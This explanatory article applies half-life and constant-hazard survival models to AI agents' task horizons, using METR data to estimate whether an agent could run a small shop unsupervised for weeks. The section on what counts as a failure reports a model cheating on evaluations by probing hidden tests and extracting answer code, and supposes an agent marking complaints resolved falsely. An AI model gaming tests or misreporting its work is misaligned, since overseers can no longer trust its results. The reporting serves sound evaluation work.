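# Half-life and constant-hazard models of AI agent failure, applied to months of unsupervised operation

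## Survival analysis and the time horizon of an agent

Half-life and constant-hazard models describe how an AI agent's chance of success falls as its work gets longer. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps to do a job. These failure models come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Doctors and engineers use it to study how long patients survive and how long machines such as pumps run, and the same mathematics describes radioactive decay.

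On software tests, the strongest agents now succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. How well such an agent would run a small business for a month, with nobody checking its work, depends on how the risk of failure builds up. One assumption is that a month is only a string of days, so an agent that can do a day's work can do a month of it. Another is that each day is like a coin flip, and thirty flips in a row will hardly ever all come up heads. Survival analysis is a way to state such assumptions precisely and check them against data.

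### Survival, hazard and half-life

Suppose a café buys 100 glasses. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that a glass is still whole after t weeks. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance that an unbroken glass breaks in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval. If one in ten of the remaining glasses breaks every week, 90 are left after the first week, 81 after the second and about 73 after the third. Fewer glasses break each week because fewer are left, but the risk to each remaining glass stays the same. The half-life, the time it takes for half the glasses to break, is about six and a half weeks.

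Now suppose the café closes after 20 weeks with 12 glasses intact. Nobody will know how long those 12 would have lasted, because observation ended before they broke. Statisticians call this censoring. Dropping the 12 from the records would leave only the broken glasses and make the batch look more fragile than it was. Recording them as breakages in week 20 would bias the result in the same direction. The records should instead list each of the 12 as having lasted at least 20 weeks. Similarly, a tester who switches off an agent after 200 hours without a failure knows only that its time to failure is longer than 200 hours.

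For an agent, S(t) is the chance that it has not failed after t hours of work, and λ is a rate per hour. The simplest assumption is that λ never changes. To see what follows, cut the t hours into n equal slices. An agent that has come through all the earlier slices fails in the next one with a chance of about λt/n, and so gets through it with a chance of about 1 − λt/n. It must get through every slice, so these chances multiply:

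S(t) ≈ (1 − λt/n)ⁿ

As the slices become thinner, the right-hand side approaches an exponential curve, and the approximation becomes exact:

S(t) = exp(−λt)

The half-life is the time at which S(t) falls to one half, which is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.693/λ. An agent with a hazard rate of 0.01 per hour has a half-life of about 69 hours.

If the hazard is constant, an agent that has worked for a month without failing is as likely to survive the next day as one that has just started. After s hours without failure, the probability of lasting another t hours is S(s + t)/S(s) = exp(−λ(s + t))/exp(−λs) = exp(−λt), which does not depend on s. This property is called memorylessness, and only exponential survival curves have it.

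In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord suggests that agents might fail at a constant rate. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. Ord remarks that it would be surprising for something that reasons to be memoryless, meaning that its chance of failing next does not depend on how long it has been working. In February 2026 he added a note saying that agents probably are not memoryless, because new analysis pointed to a hazard that falls as a task goes on. The constant rate is still a useful baseline, because departures from it help show what an agent does well or badly.

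### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known data on agents and task length come from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length in human time, which is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Its headline measure, the 50% time horizon, is the human time of tasks that an agent completes half the time.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, most of them in software, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. To measure how long the tasks take people, METR recruited professionals and timed them, typically with about four attempts at each task. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than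 an ordinary average is. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not obtain a valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used a value from an expert instead.

Agents then attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff launch six independent runs per task and look for "reward hacks", runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Human reviewers decide the doubtful cases.

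In the last step, METR plots success against the logarithm of human time, so that every doubling of task length takes up the same width, and fits an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 on the shortest tasks towards 0 on the longest. As a function of ordinary hours, the curve is log-logistic. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. Nguyen and Fithian give a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

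These data are rather coarse for survival analysis. When an agent succeeds at a four-hour task, the run is a censored observation, because the task ended before the agent failed. When it fails, the tester knows that something went wrong before the end but can't tell from the score when. Success rates at different task lengths therefore give points on a survival curve, but they don't show how the hazard changes within a single run. Reading them this way also assumes that a four-hour task resembles the first four hours of a longer one, which METR's procedure does not test.

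A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

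### Human time as the clock

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long the task takes a person. METR rejects the interpretation that an agent with "a 16-hour time horizon" can work for 16 hours without help. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A hazard rate "per hour" in these models is therefore a rate per hour of human time. A month of one person's full-time work is about 160 hours of human time (own calculation, four weeks of 40 hours), whether the agent finishes it in a month or in three days. Time the agent spends waiting for a supplier to reply does not count. An agent that does the work of five people accumulates human time five times as fast as one that does the work of one person.

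The tasks must also be single pieces of work. METR would not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A month of running a business includes both kinds of work. Answering 500 unrelated customer questions is closer to the mathematics problems, while keeping stock, prices and cash consistent with one another is closer to debugging.

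Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI systems, and found that it does so well overall but unevenly. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This unevenness matters less for day-long tasks than for short ones.

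The human timings are a more serious worry, because they are censored too. METR averages only the successful attempts. But a person who gives up after five hours has shown that the task would take them more than five hours, so leaving such attempts out makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with failed human attempts taken into account, and the horizons rose by 28–47%. A systematic error in the timings as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double barely changed in any version of the analysis. This is reassuring for anyone studying the trend, but judging how an agent would do over a month of running a business requires knowing how long the horizon actually is.

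### The size of the horizon

The last model on the original plot is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May 2026. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, or two working days, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, gives its 80% horizon as about 4 hours.

The estimate includes the words "at least" because the test was nearly too easy for the model. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of that length, including many that the agent fails. When METR (2026) introduced the current suite in January, it acknowledged that the suite contained relatively few tasks beyond the newest models' abilities. The effect was visible within a month, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting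 harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for it, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now marks all estimates above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

METR has since moved to harder tests. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Agents did worse on work that called for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that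 METR's staff considered useful.

The 16-hour figure from May 2026 is thus a lower bound for one model on one suite, and newer agents may well exceed it. Later sections use 16 hours as a round example. If 16 hours were a true half-life, an agent would complete a 40-hour week of human work without failing about 18% of the time (own calculation).

Figures from inside AI companies suggest that a 50% time horizon of 16 hours is too high for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on these tasks is therefore a few hours at most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a stricter 80% standard and estimates horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and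 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

Some of this gap comes from who was timed. METR's testers had little background in each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and the critique cites estimates that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. Work that took METR's testers 16 hours could therefore take such an expert as little as about an hour and a half (own calculation), which is close to what OpenAI observes at 50%. At 80%, the critique finds a larger gap, of 33 to 41 times, between the companies' figures and the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's data. Differences in expertise alone would not explain a gap that large, and the messiness of real work presumably accounts for much of the rest.

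METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences: a program can score every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few are "punishing". Running a shop, by contrast, involves customers, rivals and a bank balance that can run out.

All of that makes a business harder than the suite, but a business can still be trading at the end of the month after many errors, such as a late reply or a badly priced item. In the suite, a program scores each task once, when it ends, so a single uncorrected error can make the whole run fail.

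## Estimating an agent's half-life from its test results

If one uncorrected error fails the whole run, a long task is harder than a short one partly because it gives an agent more chances to make that error. In May 2025, Ord used this observation to develop a way of estimating half-lives. METR had recently published its first time-horizon results, from a suite of 170 tasks, and Ord asked what it means for an agent to manage an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one, which looks like two 8-hour tasks in a row. He proposed that the agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute the task would take a human. The second eight hours are then no harder than the first, but the agent has to get through both. On this account, METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life, which is enough to calculate its chance of success at any task length.

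### Why the rate might be constant

If a bookkeeping agent enters 99% of invoices correctly and its mistakes are independent, its chance of entering n invoices without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ. It would get through a batch of 69 without a mistake about half the time, and a batch of 138 about a quarter of the time (own calculation). Ord's rationale for the constant-hazard model has the same form, with a task treated as a long series of subtasks that must all succeed and longer tasks containing more of them.

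Few real tasks divide into equal pieces as invoices do, but under a constant hazard this doesn't matter. If λ is the failure rate per minute, the chance of getting through a 60-minute task is exp(−60λ). Six 10-minute pieces give exp(−10λ)⁶, which equals exp(−60λ), and a 20-minute piece followed by forty 1-minute pieces gives the same result. A tester therefore needs to know only how long the whole task takes a person.

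As evidence, Ord drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents. His curve lay closer to the results for some agents and further from them for others, and he judged it about as good overall as METR's own. METR's curve, which METR (2026) sets out in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, amounts to a success rate at task length t of

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls around it. The exponential curve is 0.5^(t/h), which leaves only h to adjust. A curve with two adjustable numbers can bend to fit more patterns, including accidental ones, so Ord counts a tie in favour of the simpler curve.

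### From test results to a half-life

Suppose an agent succeeds at 8 of 10 tasks that each take a person four hours. Setting exp(−4λ) equal to 0.8 gives λ = −ln(0.8)/4, or about 0.056 per hour, and a half-life of about 12 hours. If the tasks differ in length, the tester finds the λ that makes the whole set of results most probable. This is the λ that maximizes the product of exp(−λt) for each success and 1 − exp(−λt) for each failure, where t is the length of the task. Ten runs are far too few for a reliable estimate. In the example, one more success would have raised the estimated half-life to 26 hours, and one fewer would have lowered it to 8 (own calculations).

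A half-life describes the reliability of a coin flip, which few owners would accept for the payroll. Fortunately the constant-hazard model makes it easy to convert to a stricter standard. Let T_p be the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p. Then exp(−λT_p) = p, and so T_p = −ln(p)/λ. For a probability of one half, the same formula gives T_50 = −ln(0.5)/λ. Dividing one equation by the other removes λ:

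T_p = T_50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

The table applies this formula to the round example of a 16-hour half-life (last column: own calculation).

| Success rate | Horizon as a fraction of the half-life | Horizon for a 16-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 (about 1/3) | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 (about 1/7) | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 (about 1/70) | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 (about 1/700) | 83 seconds |

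An agent that has a 50% chance of completing two days' work therefore reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about a quarter of an hour or less. Each additional nine of reliability divides that length by ten. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at one length succeeds 81% of the time at twice that length.

The lower rows of the table are extrapolations. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord has concluded since his first paper that the hazard probably isn't constant, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

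The conversion also gives an idea of how long high reliability lags behind the headline 50% horizon. In METR's first results, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Ord points out that if the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, the hazard must be shrinking by that factor at every point of the task, whatever the shape of the curve. On that evidence, the hazard halved about every seven months. At that pace, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. Progress has since sped up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which would cut the wait to just under two years (own calculation).

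### Human time as a count of subtasks

The subtask rationale suggests why an agent's chance of failing a task depends on how long the task takes a person, even though the agent works several times faster. A task usually takes a person longer because it contains more separate problems, and the agent has to solve most of the same problems however quickly it works. Human time is therefore a rough count of the things that have to go right.

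Suppose an agent succeeds at 98% of the subtasks in some line of work. Its half-life is then about 34 subtasks, or between eight and nine hours of human time if each subtask takes a person 15 minutes (own calculation). The 98% includes subtasks that the agent first got wrong but then noticed and fixed.

The remaining 2% could mean that the agent randomly fails any subtask one time in fifty, or that one subtask in fifty is of a kind it can't do. Both produce the same exponential curve over a large and varied set of tasks. Repeating the same task helps distinguish them, because the agent will sometimes succeed if its failures are random but never if it lacks a necessary skill. GPT-5 failed a third of tasks on every attempt and had mixed results on another third, which suggests that both happen.

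The difference matters for a business because much of its work repeats. An agent that handled refunds, reorders and late deliveries in its first week has shown that it has the skills for them. More of the same work in the third week adds little risk that it lacks a skill, though it can still slip on any one task. In an estimate based on human time, the hundredth refund adds as much risk as the first. Such an estimate may therefore overstate the risk in long stretches of routine work, but an operation that runs for months will also meet situations that no short test contained.

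### How well the prediction holds

Ord tested the conversion formula on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent in METR's first results. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Under a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times as long, or 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, or 0.25 times as long. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise.

The noise was considerable. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of how METR fits its curve, reports that in the results behind the 59-minute figure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and at none of those that take two to four. A constant hazard that gives 60% at an hour and a half gives 36% at three hours (own calculation). Neither Ord's curve nor METR's allows a drop to zero. But METR's data has only 14 tasks between one and four hours, so the drop may mean very little.

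The ratio is much further from the prediction for a more recent agent, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, about a tenth of the 50% horizon of 12 hours, where a constant hazard would predict nearly four hours (own calculation). But some of this gap comes from METR's curve. The curve puts success on very short tasks near 100%, and Opus 4.6 occasionally failed one. Those few failures make the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR changed the data to show the agent passing every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the agent's record had improved. The 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, and the ratio went back to about a quarter.

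It is safer to test the model directly on success rates, without fitting a curve first. OpenAI reports success rates for two groups of its own research tasks, one of two to four hours and one of four to eight. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so under a constant hazard the success rate on them should be about the square of the rate on the shorter tasks. In October 2026, agents succeeded on 46% of the shorter tasks, which implies 21% on the longer ones, but they achieved 35%. OpenAI gives the March rates as 23% and 13%, and the square of 23% is only about 5% (own calculations). On these tasks, success falls more slowly with length than it would under a constant hazard.

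A tester at OpenAI who used only the shorter tasks would therefore estimate a half-life of about 2.7 hours, and one who used only the longer tasks would estimate about 4 hours (own calculation, using the midpoint of each range). The kind of work makes an even larger difference. The agents' success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. A single half-life for "research at OpenAI" would average over very different rates, and one for "running a shop" probably would too.

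Human success rates also depart from the exponential curve. In METR's first results, people succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 0.4% at 12 hours (own calculation), but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but notes that the graph pools people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person failed at a constant rate. He adds in a footnote that the same caution applies to pooling easy and hard tasks.

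Ord compared the curves only by eye and asked for a formal statistical test. He left open whether the pattern would appear outside METR's suite, and he called the constant rate "roughly true", not exact. With those limits, the constant-hazard model works well as a first estimate near the task lengths a tester has measured. Given the OpenAI figures, extending the estimate much further is risky.

### What counts as a failure

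All of these estimates start from a list of successes and failures, and sometimes that list is in dispute. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

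METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways. The table's last column shows what each result would mean for a 40-hour week of human work if the hazard were constant (own calculation).

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Chance of completing 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 9% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 68% |
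| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | over 90% |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That conclusion would be hard to reconcile with 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates to nearly seven working weeks. The lowest figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6.

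In survival analysis, discarding a doubtful run amounts to censoring it at the start, as if the tester had learned nothing from it. This is harmless only if the discarded runs would have gone about as well as the others. An agent probably cheats more often on tasks that it can't solve honestly, so discarding those runs would remove many of its likely failures and lengthen the estimated half-life. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

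For an owner who wants to leave an agent in charge, METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure makes the most sense. An agent running a shop would have no hidden answer key to find, but it could mark complaints as resolved without resolving them, and the records would look excellent for a while. The 11.3-hour figure is not a fixed property of the model, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An owner's instructions might therefore lead to more cheating or less.

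An agent can pass an automatic test without cheating and still produce unusable work. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work instead of by a program. Before estimating the half-life of an agent running a business, the tester therefore has to decide what counts as a failure, such as a wrong price, an angry customer or bankruptcy. Each type of failure has its own rate, so the half-life could be a few hours for wrong prices and many months for bankruptcy.

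### The scarcity of long tasks

Even when everyone agrees on the scoring, an estimate of a long half-life depends on very few tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. For an agent with a horizon of 12 or 16 hours, the results on a handful of tasks determine where its success curve crosses 50%.

A few tasks can change an estimated horizon substantially, as METR found when it recalculated its horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most agents' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the change came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in machine-learning research. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which the previous version of Claude Opus had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on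 the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply reflects this sensitivity to a few tasks.

The lengths of the long tasks are also less certain than those of the short ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. METR compared its guesses with actual timings where it had both, and estimates that about 80% of guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those that someone overestimated, so an agent that completes them gets credit for more hours than it should.

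METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, observing how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to a suite with no noise. The correction cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about a third, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and to 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. METR warns against reading much into the exact numbers because the extrapolation is very uncertain. Still, a half-life of 12 hours would give the agent about a 10% chance of completing a 40-hour week, compared with about 0.5% for a half-life of 5 hours 20 minutes (own calculation).

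The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 suite should make the newest estimates depend less on a few items. According to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If this means their half-life is 40 hours, their 99% horizon is only about 35 minutes (own calculation).

In principle, the constant-hazard model gets around the shortage by letting a tester estimate a long half-life from short tasks. An agent with a half-life of 160 hours, a month of full-time human work, should fail about 3.4 of every 100 eight-hour tasks, and one with a half-life of 80 hours should fail about 6.7 (own calculation). To tell the two agents apart, the tester has to detect a difference of about three failures in 100 runs, which a few faulty tasks or disputed scores could create or hide.

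## Calculating the failure rate that weeks or months of business require

Whether a half-life of 80 or 160 hours is long enough depends on the business. The earlier calculation used an agent's failure rate to find its chance of success. To find the half-life a business needs, its owner can reverse that calculation by deciding how likely the business must be to survive and then solving for the failure rate.

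### What ends the business

For an unsupervised business, the definition of failure should be narrow and cover only terminal failures, which the business can't recover from without outside help. A small online shop could suffer one in three ways. It could become insolvent, meaning unable to pay what it owes. The agent could cause irreversible harm, such as by publishing customers' card details or sending the shop's cash to a fraudster. Or the agent could stall, perhaps because it is waiting for a reply that will never come. A stall that a nearby supervisor would fix in an afternoon lasts for the rest of the period when nobody is watching.

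Mediocre work doesn't count as a terminal failure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. A shop whose product descriptions fall below that standard may sell less but can stay open.

Each kind of terminal failure has its own hazard rate, and the shop has to avoid all of them. If they occur independently, their survival probabilities multiply, which means that their rates add:

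S(t) = exp(−λ₁t) × exp(−λ₂t) × exp(−λ₃t) = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)t)

The owner can therefore set a separate limit for each kind of failure. If the owner accepts a 5% chance of insolvency, a 4% chance of a stall and a 1% chance of an irreversible harmful act, the survival probability is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 90% (own calculation).

### The required rate

The next step is to choose a period and convert it to human time, such as 160 hours for four weeks of one person's work. METR (2026) counts a month as 167 working hours, which makes little difference here. The owner then chooses a survival probability S and solves S = exp(−λt) for the rate:

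λ = −ln(S)/t

An agent with a 90% chance of running for 160 hours without failing has a failure rate λ of 0.105/160, or about 0.00066 failures per hour. Its half-life is 0.693/λ, or about 1,050 hours. The table gives the required hourly failure rate and the half-life for three periods (own calculations).

| Human time | 50% survival | 90% survival | 99% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (1 week) | 0.017; 40 hours | 0.0026; 263 hours | 0.00025; 2,760 hours |
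| 160 hours (4 weeks) | 0.0043; 160 hours | 0.00066; 1,050 hours | 0.000063; 11,000 hours |
| 520 hours (13 weeks) | 0.0013; 520 hours | 0.00020; 3,420 hours | 0.000019; 35,900 hours |

The required half-life grows in proportion to the period, but much faster with the survival target. A 99% chance of getting through one week requires a longer half-life than a 90% chance of getting through four. The longest half-life in the table, 35,900 hours, is about 17 years of one person's full-time work.

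The right target depends on what the owner would lose if the agent failed. METR suggests that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failure has serious consequences or the results are hard to check. A 98% chance of lasting 160 hours without failure requires a half-life of about 5,500 hours. The target also depends on how often the period will repeat. A shop with a 90% chance of surviving each four-week period has only a 25% chance of surviving a year, or 13 periods (own calculations).

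### Comparison with a 16-hour half-life

For an agent with a half-life of 16 hours, 160 hours of work is ten half-lives. Its chance of getting through them without a failure is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A 90% chance would require a half-life 66 times longer.

METR estimated 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The next table shows the chance of survival at each end of that interval (own calculations).

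| Half-life | 40 hours | 160 hours | 520 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4% | 0.0002% | effectively zero |
| 16 hours | 18% | 0.1% | effectively zero |
| 55 hours | 60% | 13% | 0.1% |

The upper end of the interval is only six and a half times the lower end, but it implies a chance of surviving 160 hours that is about 60,000 times higher. Over many half-lives, a small error in the half-life produces a large error in the chance of survival, so a figure such as 0.1% is imprecise. The comparison with the 90% target is much less sensitive to these errors, because even a half-life of 55 hours is 19 times too short.

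The gap remains if the calculation starts from a different point on METR's curve. The model's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, so its chance of success over 160 hours, or 40 such stretches, is 0.8⁴⁰, about 0.01%. METR found that other reasonable curves could up to double the 80% horizons of recent models. With an 80% horizon of 8 hours, the chance would still be only about 1% (own calculations).

These figures extrapolate to 160 hours from a suite in which no task takes more than 30 hours. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, as Ord now thinks it does, the agent's chances over a month are better than those in the table. They could also be worse, because running a shop may involve work that is harder for agents than software. METR reported in January 2026 that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. If that gap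 still applied, an agent with a 16-hour half-life on software would have a half-life of 10 to 24 minutes on work that involves clicking through suppliers' websites (own calculation).

### Human time, running time and calendar time

The half-life of 1,050 hours is measured in the time a person would need to do the work, so it does not mean about six weeks of continuous operation. If the agent works four times as fast as a person, it finishes 160 hours of human work in 40 hours of running time, over a four-week period that lasts 672 calendar hours. The table expresses the same 90% chance of surviving those four weeks in human working hours, running hours and calendar hours (own calculations).

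| Clock | Hours in four weeks | Required failures per hour | Required half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 160 | 0.00066 | 1,050 hours |
| Running time | 40 | 0.0026 | 263 hours |
| Calendar time | 672 | 0.00016 | 4,420 hours |

Confusing calendar hours with hours of human work can make an agent look much safer than it is. If a seller advertises 0.00066 failures per hour and means calendar hours, the shop's chance of going four weeks without a failure is 64% rather than 90%. Logs usually record running time or calendar time, so an owner has to find out how long the agent's work would have taken a person before comparing its record with METR's horizons.

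The required half-life also grows with the amount of work. A shop that needs three people takes 480 hours of human work in four weeks. An agent with a 90% chance of doing one person's job for four weeks has a 73% chance (0.9³) of doing all three. Raising that to 90% requires a half-life of about 3,160 hours (own calculations). These figures assume that a terminal failure in any of the three jobs closes the shop.

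How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR timed people who were new to each task, so a month's work for an experienced shopkeeper might count as more than 160 hours by METR's measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a tenfold difference for experts. If the gap were that large here, the month would count as 1,600 hours, and an agent would need a half-life of about 10,500 hours to have a 90% chance of finishing it without failing (own calculation). The gap is probably much smaller for routine work such as packing slips and refunds.

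An employee's month usually also includes some help from a manager. METR says its suite has no tasks that involve back-and-forth with a person, so its results don't show whether an agent with a very long time horizon could replace an employee who gets ordinary feedback, or one who works entirely alone.

Finally, some risks don't depend on how much work the agent does. A password can expire or a supplier can close an account while the agent is idle. To include these risks, the owner can multiply each rate by the number of hours on its own clock and add the results:

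S = exp(−(λ_human × human hours + λ_calendar × calendar hours))

Suppose an event of this kind stalls the shop once a year on average. Over four weeks, that accounts for nearly three-quarters of the risk that a 90% target allows. The agent's own mistakes must then be rare enough to give a half-life of about 3,900 hours of human time, instead of 1,050 (own calculation). Paying someone to answer an alarm would be a much easier way to reach the target, but the operation would no longer be fully unsupervised.

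### Chains and streams

The comparison with a 16-hour half-life assumes that any failed task ends the business. That holds for a chain of tasks that must all succeed, like the subtasks in Ord's rationale. Much of a shop's work, however, consists of separate tasks, where a failed order costs money but doesn't affect the next one.

If a month's work is 160 orders that would each take a person an hour, an agent with a half-life of 16 hours completes any one of them with a probability of 0.5^(1/16), or 95.8%. Its chance of completing all 160 is the same 0.1% as before, but the shop doesn't need every order to succeed. On average, about 6.8 orders fail each month, and if the failures are independent, the number will be between 3 and 12 in about 95% of months (own calculations).

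The expected loss from a stream is the number of tasks, multiplied by the chance that each fails and the cost of a failure:

expected loss = N × (1 − p) × c

If a failed order costs the shop $100 in refunds and wasted stock, failures among the 160 orders cost it about $680 a month. If each successful order earns $20, the successful ones bring in about $3,060, so the shop is about $2,390 ahead before it pays for the agent and other overheads (own calculations).

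A stream breaks even when a failure costs p/(1 − p) times the profit on a success. For these one-hour orders, that ratio is about 23. The table shows the ratio when the same 160 hours are divided into longer tasks, still with a half-life of 16 hours (own calculations).

| Length of each task | Number of tasks | Success rate | Expected failures | Break-even cost of a failure, as a multiple of the profit on a success |
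|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 160 | 95.8% | 6.8 | 23 |
| 4 hours | 40 | 84% | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| 8 hours | 20 | 71% | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 16 hours | 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 40 hours | 4 | 18% | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| 160 hours | 1 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.001 |

The number of failures falls as tasks get longer, but each failure destroys more work. The shop loses about 4% of its work with one-hour tasks and 82% with week-long tasks. An owner who can divide the work into small, independent pieces will therefore get much more done with the same agent.

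The agent's half-life on the shop's own work still matters. If it were about 4 hours, as estimated from OpenAI's longer research tasks, about 25 of the 160 orders would fail each month. The shop would then lose money if a failed order cost more than about five times the profit on a successful one (own calculation).

Failed orders can also bankrupt a shop without any single large mistake. If a failed order costs $500 instead of $100, the shop in the example loses about $330 a month and uses up a $2,000 reserve in about six months (own calculation). A constant hazard describes this kind of insolvency badly, because the risk is close to zero while the reserve is full and rises as it drains. The shop would still be open at the end of a one-month trial.

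Real businesses mix the two structures, because even separate orders share a price list, a stock count and a bank account. If the agent enters a wrong price in the list, it can lose money on every order that follows. The average loss per month might be the same as with independent failures, but most months would have no losses and one would have a very large loss, so the owner would need a larger reserve.

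For a mixed business, the useful quantity is q, the share of failures that are terminal. If the agent fails at a rate of λ per hour and each failure has the same chance of being terminal, the terminal failure rate is qλ. A half-life of 16 hours means about 0.043 failures per hour, while a 90% chance of lasting four weeks requires a rate of no more than 0.00066 terminal failures per hour. Dividing the second rate by the first gives q = 0.015, so the shop can reach its target if no more than about one failure in 66 is terminal. The limit is one in 19 with a half-life of 55 hours and one in 124 with a half-life of 8.5 hours (own calculations).

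A limit of one in 66 is much less daunting than a survival probability of 0.1%. An owner can make some otherwise terminal failures harmless in advance, for example by capping the size of payments or keeping backups that the agent can't delete. An agent that repairs its own errors would lower the share further. But the owner can't calculate q from METR's scores, because they count both a slightly wrong answer and a destroyed database simply as failures.

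### The cost of a successful long task

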